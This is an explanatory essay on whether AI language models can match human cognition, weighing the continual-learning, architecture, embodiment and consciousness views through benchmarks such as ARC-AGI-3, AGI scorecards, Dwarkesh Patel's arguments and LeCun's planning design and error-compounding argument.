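# Can AI match human cognition? Four views on what language models lack: continual learning, architecture, a body, or consciousness

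## What it would mean for AI to match human cognition

A large language model, the core of products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. These models now converse, write software and answer expert questions well enough that some people in the industry think the old goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human mental ability, has been met. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The field has no generally accepted definition or test either.

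Many researchers think language models still lack something, but they disagree about what it is. Four views are common. The continual-learning view is that adding lasting learning from experience to today's models would be enough to match human cognition. The architecture view is that matching it requires components built for planning and for metacognition, which is monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to control it. The embodiment view is that models need a body acting in the world, social interaction, or both. The consciousness view is that subjective experience performs cognitive functions that a system without it cannot fully perform.

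### How language models work

Developers start by cutting a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. What it assigns depends on its weights, the numbers inside the network that training sets. Write θ for all the weights together. The first stage of training, called pretraining, adjusts θ to make this quantity small over the training text:

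$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual next token, so the formula gives the model's average surprisal on real text. Training on this seemingly narrow task rewards whatever lowers that average, including some knowledge of physics and law, which helps a model predict the next line of a physics solution or a courtroom scene.

In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Training then shifts the weights to make the kinds of output that led to success more likely, without anyone having to write out a worked solution. Further training shapes how the model behaves towards its users. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Brockman's remark, as the product of years of work on pretraining,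 reinforcement learning and alignment.

After training, the weights normally stop changing. A model in use is the function $p_\theta(\text{next token} \mid \text{context})$ with its weights θ fixed, the same for every user until the company releases a new version. Only the context varies, and it has to fit in the context window, which is the text a model can read at once. A model can still do better at a task because of something in the window, such as worked examples or a correction from the user. Researchers call this in-context learning. When the window is cleared, whatever the model learned there is lost unless it has been saved elsewhere.

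Two practices let models do much more within this arrangement. Current models write out step-by-step reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. Each step joins the context, so later steps can build on it. Developers also run models as agents, using a program called a harness that lets the model search the web, run code or click on a screen, feeds the results back into the context, and repeats. The agent can keep notes in files and read them later. When the context gets too long, the harness can have the model summarize it and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. Information can therefore outlast a context window without any change to the model's weights.

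A report that a model cannot do something describes its weights and its harness together, and the harness's effect is easy to underrate. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at them, though it had already solved a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step. With the same weights, but with its reasoning kept and compaction switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

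### Three meanings of "match"

People who argue over whether AI matches human cognition may mean any of three things by "matches": equal results on tasks, equal ability to learn new tasks, or the same kind of inner process.

If matching human cognition means getting equal results, someone has to choose the tasks and the people to compare against. Proposed tasks range from Turing's imitation game, which tests conversation, to the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A system that beats the sample's median on every ability does better than at least half the sample on each. People call this "human level", but they also use the term for beating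 99% of the sample on every ability, which is far harder.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. GPT-6 Astra has more or less met that standard on the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% in a harness that kept its reasoning between steps. In that second harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed and deterministic.

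How fast Astra learns depends on whether its training is counted. It learns a new game faster than most people, but it was trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, and some researchers consider that disqualifying. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person and to have read far less. The result is also good evidence only about short periods of learning. ARC Prize's human testers got through about nine games in a 90-minute session, or ten minutes a game, whereas a new employee learns for months and is expected to remember what went wrong half a year earlier.

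Matching human cognition could also mean having the same kind of inner process, which equal scores cannot establish by themselves. Musser gives a case where the processes seem to differ. In people, language is a separate faculty. Some patients with brain damage lose the ability to understand or speak words but can still do mathematics and play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning. How much this difference matters depends on what one wants from a match. It hardly matters to an employer, but it could be most of the question for someone asking whether a model understands its own words or feels anything. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave process out and judge only what a system can accomplish.

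People often misunderstand each other because they switch between these meanings. Someone might say that because an AI has no body, it doesn't really know what "heavy" means. That is a claim about process, specifically about grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. Someone might instead say that the lack of a body will make the AI misjudge which box a person can lift, which is a claim about results that we can test.

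### What would refute each view

The four views also differ in logical form. The continual-learning view is a sufficiency claim, that adding continual learning to today's models would give them the capacity. It is false if a system has continual learning and still falls short. The architecture, embodiment and consciousness views are necessity claims, that no system can have the capacity without the ingredient in question. A single system with the capacity but not the ingredient would refute the corresponding view.

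This makes the necessity claims easier to challenge today. Many models already lack a body and purpose-built planning components, and each new ability they show could be a counterexample to a claim that such models could never have it. The sufficiency claim can't be tested directly until someone builds a continual learner, meaning a model that improves from experience throughout use while keeping its earlier abilities. A model that reads its own old notes does this only in part, if at all.

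Supporting a necessity claim is much harder than attacking it. If current models plan badly, they may need a planning component, more training on long tasks, or a harness that doesn't delete their plans (GPT-5.6 Sol's harness did). When a system lacks five things at once, its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. A necessity claim also has to hold for the next model, which is why it can lose so much support in a year.

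But a counterexample works only if the system really lacks the ingredient, and that is easier to check for some views than for others. It is easy to see whether a system has a robot body. Whether it has a social life is less clear, because a chatbot learned from text that people wrote to one another and is used in conversation. Checking for planning machinery would require looking inside the network, since training might have produced something that plans without any engineer designing it. That would count against the architecture view as defined above, which requires components built for the purpose, but not against the weaker idea that some sort of planning machinery is needed. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so a defender of the consciousness view who is shown a machine that does everything a person does can reply that it must be conscious. Defenders of the sufficiency claim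 can similarly say of any disappointing system that it didn't have proper continual learning.

The four views are also less mutually exclusive than their labels suggest. Someone who thinks minds need bodies can also think they need lasting memory, and the three necessity claims could all be true. The sufficiency claim, however, conflicts with the other three. If today's kind of model plus continual learning fully matched human cognition without a body, the part of the embodiment view that requires one would be false.

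### Attempts to measure the gap

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), a paper with 33 authors, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It measures how close a system comes using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from intelligence testing, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups and many narrow ones. The theory is based on about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which tests the same people tend to do well or badly on. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the theory, gives each a tenth of the total score, and breaks each into narrower tasks with sample questions. There is no fixed dataset, so a grader judges whether the system can do each task using the best tests available at the time. A total of 100% counts as AGI.

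They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
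| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the only ability on which GPT-5 scores zero. The sample questions cover everyday things, such as the name of a person the system met yesterday, the ending of the user's draft novel, or the balance-sheet format agreed on earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deficit "amnesia". The usual remedy is to put everything into a very long context. They call this a "capability contortion", meaning that a strength in one area is used to compensate for a weakness in another, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

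This looks like strong support for the continual-learning view, but by the scorecard's arithmetic, fixing memory storage would be enough for the GPT-5 of 2025 only if it also raised the other scores. Full marks for memory storage, with nothing else changed, would bring its total to 67. The 33 points still missing are mostly in speed, working memory, retrieval and vision. Better memory might raise some of those scores too, but the scorecard gives no reason to count on it. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) comes close to the continual-learning view, arguing that a breakthrough there may be all that is needed, along with ordinary research and engineering on vision, hallucinations and a few other weak spots. That argument relies heavily on the ordinary engineering. Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the scorecard, put even odds on a score above 95% by the end of 2028.

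Whether it fails for the models of late 2026 is harder to say, because the scores are old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still took its frontier-model figures from the same table. The research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Astra came after that. At least one zero on the scorecard is probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on "adaptation", the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback on one's own moves, which is a large part of what Astra does in ARC-AGI-3.

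The scorecard also makes assumptions that the other three views would not accept. It deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch, treating them as equipment the mind uses rather than as part of the mind. Planning is worth one point out of a hundred, and understanding other people's mental states is worth two. Metacognition has no heading, though the four points for avoiding hallucinations reward something like it. The theory the scorecard borrows is also based on factor analysis, which picks up only the ways people differ from one another. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree would not show up, so a machine could lack it without losing a point.

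The DeepMind framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 instead divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (including planning), problem solving and social cognition. Generation includes control of a body or a robot. Testers would give a system a wide range of unpublished tasks, give the same tasks to a sample of people under the same conditions, and then plot where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. Nobody has yet published such a profile for a real model, and the three in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarcest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

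The two frameworks differ on whether saved notes count as memory, a question that the continual-learning view cannot avoid. Suppose an agent recalls last week's meeting perfectly because it wrote a file and reads it every morning. Burnell and colleagues would have reason to give it credit, because they want to test the whole system, built-in tools included, and to stay neutral about how its memory works. They do worry, though, about tools that turn a memory test into a search test. Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a contortion, in which the file makes up for an inability to store new memories. Their definition doesn't quite settle the matter, however. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, faults it for not stating whether performance under prompting is meant to be enough.

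## The view that continual learning is the missing piece

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks the memory an agent gets from rereading its notes every morning is a poor substitute for how a human employee learns. He makes this case in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025).

### Patel's case

Patel's evidence came from the more than a hundred hours he had spent building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work, and it bothered him that they stayed at 5. His human editors became very good without anyone designing a training programme for them, by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and changing how they worked. A new hire who started at 3 and improved by a tenth of a point every working day would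 match the model after a month and reach 9 after three.

The models did learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, its early suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph and told the model he had, its next suggestions could be good. The model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. His complaint is mostly that models don't retain what they learn.

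Patel explains why written notes don't solve this by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student will manage it, however good the notes get. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he applied the same analogy to agents that leave files for their successors.

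The analogy is strongest for skills that people can't put into words. In Patel's other example, the coding tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimization he had worked out with it, because the summary of the session had left out the reason for the optimization. This example is weaker, since a better summary would have prevented the mistake. Patel also grants that software is unusually easy to capture in text.

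Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. He thought that if progress stopped in 2025, AI would eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs. But he expected AI's value to jump suddenly once models could learn on the job, because copies of a model can pool what they learn, while a person can learn only one job at a time.

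Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the models' shortfall was a matter of degree. People at work notice what went well or badly and adjust, and models could do the same through reinforcement learning. Models were worse at judging their own work and learned less from each attempt, but they were improving at both. Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs. The software agents of mid-2025 couldn't match a person given three hours, mostly, he thought, because they were bad agents or got confused. He allowed that Patel's podcast work might be an exception.

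### What Patel revised

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel criticised AI companies for paying for practice environments that taught models particular skills, such as building financial models in Excel. He argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn on the job, and that AGI was not close if they wouldn't. He described a biologist who spends part of her time deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that one could easily train a model for that. Patel argued that nobody will build a training pipeline for each such judgement, because a job contains hundreds of them and each laboratory prepares its slides differently. Companies still have a reason to train common skills in advance, since teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it. Patel accepted this for using web browsers, but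 not for knowledge specific to one firm.

He put human-level continual learning five to ten years away, which fits his earlier date of 2032. He also rejected a proposed shortcut, in which companies automate AI research and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from experience. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century.

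By June 2026 he was more hopeful about methods. A year earlier he had seen no obvious way to fit continuous learning into language models, but in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* he wrote that architecture no longer seemed to be the fundamental bottleneck. He described how this learning might work at the end of 2027, though he gave no probability for it. An AI would work alongside someone for a week, the user would give it a thumbs up, and the underlying model would absorb what it had learned.

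In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his mind because AI had settled hundreds of important questions in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem that took it 88 hours, and he thinks AI research rewards the same persistence and ability to connect distant ideas. His forecast now relied mainly on AI speeding up AI research, a shortcut he had dismissed eleven months earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had argued for this shortcut in reply to Patel's original essay. Kokotajlo gave even odds of on-the-job learning by the end of 2028 because he expected automated programmers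 to speed up the research.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, eleven days after the November essay, Patel repeated that missing learning abilities hold models back. He said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, he no longer believes that people must supply those abilities before AI can take over AI research.

The new route depends on a step for which there is less evidence. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli points out that findings about faster AI research don't show that automated researchers could quickly produce expert ability in every other field. That may depend on collecting data in those fields, which he considers a plausible bottleneck but hasn't studied closely. Patel's own June essay gives a reason to worry about this. He argued that models had improved more slowly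 at using websites than at coding, partly because a thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a program but can't all try the same Amazon checkout. The same problem arises in fields like politics, where an election can't be rerun for practice.

### Sufficient, or just the biggest obstacle?

The continual-learning view is the strong claim that continual learning is all that language models lack. A weaker claim, which is common, is that the lack of continual learning is the main thing holding today's models back, or one of the main things. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning, says researchers often call continual learning a major missing component. It is much harder to find anyone who explicitly makes the strong claim.

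Patel came closest to saying that continual learning is the only missing piece when he wrote in June 2025 that an AI capable of online learning "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" with no further algorithmic progress. Six months later, he predicted that by 2030 the companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and he would be saying that AGI also needed "X, Y, and Z". The two statements don't strictly conflict, because partial progress isn't a full solution, but the second suggests he didn't think continual learning was the only missing piece.

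Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* collects the positions of several prominent researchers who are treated in this debate as Patel's allies or opponents. None of these positions amounts to the strong claim.

- Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck. But he told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people", which is a further defect. A chapter of that interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, concerns his company's plan for a model that learns from deployment.
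- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it looks. He was talking about its difficulty, and a problem can be easy without being the last one.
- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. He may not even think it necessary for most office work. Patel's 2025 essay takes issue with Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken for expecting companies to automate white-collar jobs within five years by collecting data on each task, even if AI progress stalled.
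- Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected a major change in the algorithms and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning.

Douglas's prediction has not held up so far. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, told Patel in September 2026 that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates.

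*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* comes closest to defending the strong claim. It suggests that the path to AGI may be shorter than expected if methods for updating weights scale up "and no other major obstacle emerges". The second condition assumes most of what the strong claim asserts. Khoja and Hiscott's version also depends on a condition, that engineering work addresses other weaknesses.

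A broader definition of continual learning can also make the strong claim true. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. A machine that did all this might well match people. But working out which problem to solve is a large part of what proponents of the architecture view think is missing, so the two views would no longer conflict.

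### Sutton and Javed's big world

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, a more radical approach than adding memory to a language model. Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

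Their argument starts from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent must therefore rely on approximations and keep updating them. Suppose the world contains N equally common situations, each needing its own response, and an agent can store only C responses, where C is far smaller than N. If it stops learning, it will be right at most C/N of the time. But experience tends to come in long runs from one part of the world, such as one company or city. An agent that keeps learning can use its limited capacity for the part it is in, then relearn when it moves. It can then be right nearly all the time, even if the world never changes.

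The hypothesis also explains their objection to learning from people. A model trained on human text learns to predict what a person would say next. Sutton wants agents that predict what will happen when they act and then find out whether they were right. Such an agent would need no separate training phase. He and Javed call synthetic data, or machine-generated training material, "a big mistake". On their hypothesis, any simulator leaves out most of the world, so an agent that practises in one will miss whatever it leaves out. Patel is more willing to use simulation. In one speculative proposal, which he calls dreaming, a model builds a simulation of a user's work and spends large amounts of computing power practising in it.

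AI's successes in mathematics are little evidence against the big world hypothesis, even though they seem to count against Sutton and Javed because those systems started from human text. A proof checker contains everything that decides whether a proof is correct, whereas a video editor has to satisfy an audience that no such program contains. The argument is weaker where it infers that constant updating requires constant changes in the weights. A model with frozen weights also adapts to its particular situation when someone fills its context window with the right material.

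### Could better context be enough?

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, based his 2025 reply to Patel on that possibility. He called continual learning as Patel describes it "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought Patel's models did poorly because nobody had given them what an employee knows. Lambert had never met anyone who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model could easily read. One model's estimate put everything he had published on Interconnects at only 500,000 tokens, few enough to fit in the largest context windows already available. He expected models to handle context better in 2026, and in-context learning to feel like rapid adaptation in about 2027.

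Lambert doesn't think such systems will learn as people do, or that they need to. Engineers got from the Wright brothers' plane to the Boeing 737 without replicating a bird. He concedes that this sort of learning may not produce the raw intelligence and autonomy that some AI leaders call superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, from October 2026, he expects models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, but he doesn't expect the resulting research to make them "dramatically different in nature". He therefore also disagrees with Patel's newer forecast.

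GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a better harness, which supports Lambert's view. Patel himself put Lambert's case well in June 2026, when he asked why, if an employee takes six months to become useful, we couldn't fit those six months of experience into a model's context window.

Patel answers that this takes too much memory. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token to refer back to. For Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, he puts this at 320 kilobytes per token. Training packs 15 trillion tokens into 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, or about 0.075 bits per token. The context therefore takes about 35 million times as much storage per token as the weights do. An hour of video is around a million tokens, so that model would need about 320 gigabytes to store it. A thousand hours, roughly six months of full-time work, would need 320 terabytes for a single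 user.

Newer designs store much less, and an agent doesn't have to keep every frame, so the figures don't rule out Lambert's approach. They do mean that something has to compress the experience. Lambert would leave that to summaries and search. Patel thinks people learn by compressing experience into intuitions, and that this compression is part of what lets them generalize.

### The amount of data

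A model could keep learning for years, forget nothing, and still need far more examples than a person. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a podcast essay from June 2026, Patel estimates how much language a person takes in while growing up. He assumes about 2,000 words an hour, heard or read. With 15 waking hours a day, that gives

$$2{,}000 \times 15 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 200\ \text{million words}$$

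by the age of 18. Words and tokens are near enough the same at this scale. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure, and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times. Patel's own phrase, "close to a million fold", fits the top of the range.

Some people reply that evolution did our pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but 3 billion letters at two bits each take only about 0.75 gigabytes, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution may instead have found good settings and goals for a learner that still has to learn within a lifetime. This explains how people could need less data, but it doesn't give a language model the same advantage.

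A better reply is that people don't learn from words alone. Patel accepts that counting everything the senses deliver would bring the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If people take in 10 to 100 billion tokens and models take in 10 to 100 trillion, the gap shrinks to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. He doubts that the extra data does much for general intelligence, since people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. But they still have their other senses, so the comparison shows only that no single sense is essential.

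Bigger models also learn more from each token, and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections against about 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. Patel uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study to show how little this helps:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here L is the average surprisal, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Making N infinite removes the middle term. If the original model split its computing budget in the best way between size and data, the last term can then grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before L returns to its old value. The data needed falls by a factor of

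$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5$$

with the study's values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Patel rounds this to ten. Even an infinitely large model would leave most of a 50,000-fold gap in place. The formula describes one way of building and training models, though, and a new method could have a different curve.

Comparing how people and models learn a new skill should be fairer than comparing how they learn from scratch. Patel notes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more data. A participant in the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the teenager is only fine-tuning after years of experience of the world. Patel answers that the gap is still at least a thousandfold if all sixteen years are counted. Trained models also still need a lot of data for each new skill.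 An educated person, he writes, doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but companies hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill. The model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

The comparison looks different inside the context window, where Astra picked up the ARC-AGI-3 games faster than most people. But Patel argues that this efficiency disappears when developers try to move the learning into the weights. A feature in the code editor Cursor continuously learns which suggested edits users accept, but it draws on more than 400 million requests a day, all serving the same objective. A model that learned this way would count as a continual learner, but the video editor in Patel's example has far less feedback to learn from, because it comes from one boss.

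## The view that planning and self-monitoring need their own machinery

A human video editor can improve from little feedback partly because she can picture how a cut will look before making it and notice when she isn't sure about it. Picturing the cut takes a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Noticing her doubt is metacognition. On the architecture view, training a language model on more text and tasks won't bring either ability up to a human level, so engineers will have to build components for them.

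### Older designs

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing Soar in the early 1980s. It is a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of memories and processes intended to support every kind of thinking. In each cycle, rules that match the current situation propose actions and Soar picks one. If the rules don't settle the choice, settling it becomes a subgoal, which Soar may pursue, for instance, by trying the candidates in an internal model. It then stores the result as a new rule, so that it doesn't have to repeat the process next time. John Anderson's ACT-R has separate modules for vision, movement, memory and goals, and a central system that applies one rule roughly every 50 milliseconds. Psychologists use it to predict how long people take to do a task and where they make mistakes.

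Both systems have purpose-built machinery for choosing what to do next, but neither came close to the breadth of a language model, largely because people had to write so much of the systems' knowledge by hand. This is evidence against the idea that such machinery is enough, but not against the architecture view, which holds only that it is necessary.

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues made a case for this view by comparing people with a DeepMind neural network that had learned the Atari game Frostbite from about 924 hours of play. The human player scored far higher after two hours of practice. People can also switch goals at once, for example to finishing with the lowest possible score, while the network would need retraining. Lake and colleagues attributed these differences to people building causal models of the game and planning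 with them. They took no position on whether a machine should learn the ingredients of such models or have them built in, so their argument supports the need for a world model more than the need for a hand-made one.

### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants the machine to learn its world model but wants engineers to lay out the parts. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes six modules. In a delivery robot they would work like this:

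- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the robot's sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts which state would follow from an action.
- The cost module turns any state, real or imagined, into a number for how bad it is. Designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, which covers things like damage or a low battery. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
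- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.
- Short-term memory holds past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

Planning is then a search. Write $s_0$ for the current state, $a_t$ for the action at step t, C for the cost and Pred for the world model. The actor looks for

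$$\arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1}=\mathrm{Pred}(s_t,a_t)$$

The best plan is the sequence of actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost. Suppose a robot can take a short corridor or a long one, and the short one ends at a door that is locked in the evening. After one move, the short corridor has the lower cost, 2 against 3, because the robot is nearer its destination. After two moves, the short corridor would leave the robot at a locked door, with a cost of 6, while the long one would have brought it to its destination, with a cost of 0. The short corridor totals 8 and the long one 3, so the robot takes the long one. It carries out only the first move, then looks again and makes a new plan.

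In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system finds out how good an action is by trying it. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, point out that this planner doesn't have to try an action to judge it, because it can apply its cost function to imagined states. LeCun also wants the system to train a fast, reactive policy to copy the actions that slow planning has found, much as Soar stores the outcome of a deadlock as a rule.

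Ten possible actions at each of twenty steps give 10²⁰ sequences, too many to search one by one. LeCun's modules are differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost, and adjust the whole plan to reduce it. He also wants the system to plan at several levels. In his example of travelling from New York University to Paris, the top-level plan is to get to the airport and catch a plane. The level below uses distance to the airport as its cost, and plans how to reach the street and find a taxi.

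Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), an earlier outline of the proposal, says that nobody had worked out how to build and train the configurator. This is a serious gap because the configurator handles executive control. It takes input from every other module and sets them up for each task, which makes it the closest thing in the design to metacognition.

### The compounding-error argument

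LeCun has a separate argument that language models can't do without a redesign. In the lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he supposed that each token a model produces has a probability e of taking it outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With e = 0.01 that is about 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. He called such models "doomed".

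The arithmetic is right, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions it needs: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and a model never recovers from an error. LeCun knew about at least the independence assumption, since a version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* states it.

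Dropping the third assumption changes the result most. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Let r be the chance per step of getting back on track. Then the chance of being on track after n steps is

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

If e is still 0.01 and r is 0.2, this levels off at about 95% however long the answer gets. Miranda proposes testing which formula fits real systems but reports no results, so the 0.2 is only an illustration.

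One could defend LeCun by saying that he meant e to cover only fatal errors, those after which the model can't reach a correct answer. But then e is no longer the rate of visible mistakes, and it might be tiny for a model that can write "that's wrong, start again." To argue from frequent mistakes that long answers are hopeless, one would have to measure how often those mistakes are fatal.

Even if all three assumptions held, the formula would leave a lot of room for improvement. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round. If p is the chance of getting a step right, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

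$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% therefore takes the length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693.

Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumptions by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly, but without written reasoning, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Its errors weren't independent, which made its results worse than LeCun's formula allows. When the experimenters planted wrong answers in earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, and making the models larger didn't help. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the general danger that,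 after one error, a model builds everything else on corrupted text.

In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, past mistakes didn't cause new ones in models that reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go. Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, hold on, is that correct?", which *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) classifies as self-checking, though writing such a sentence doesn't prove that a model is checking anything.

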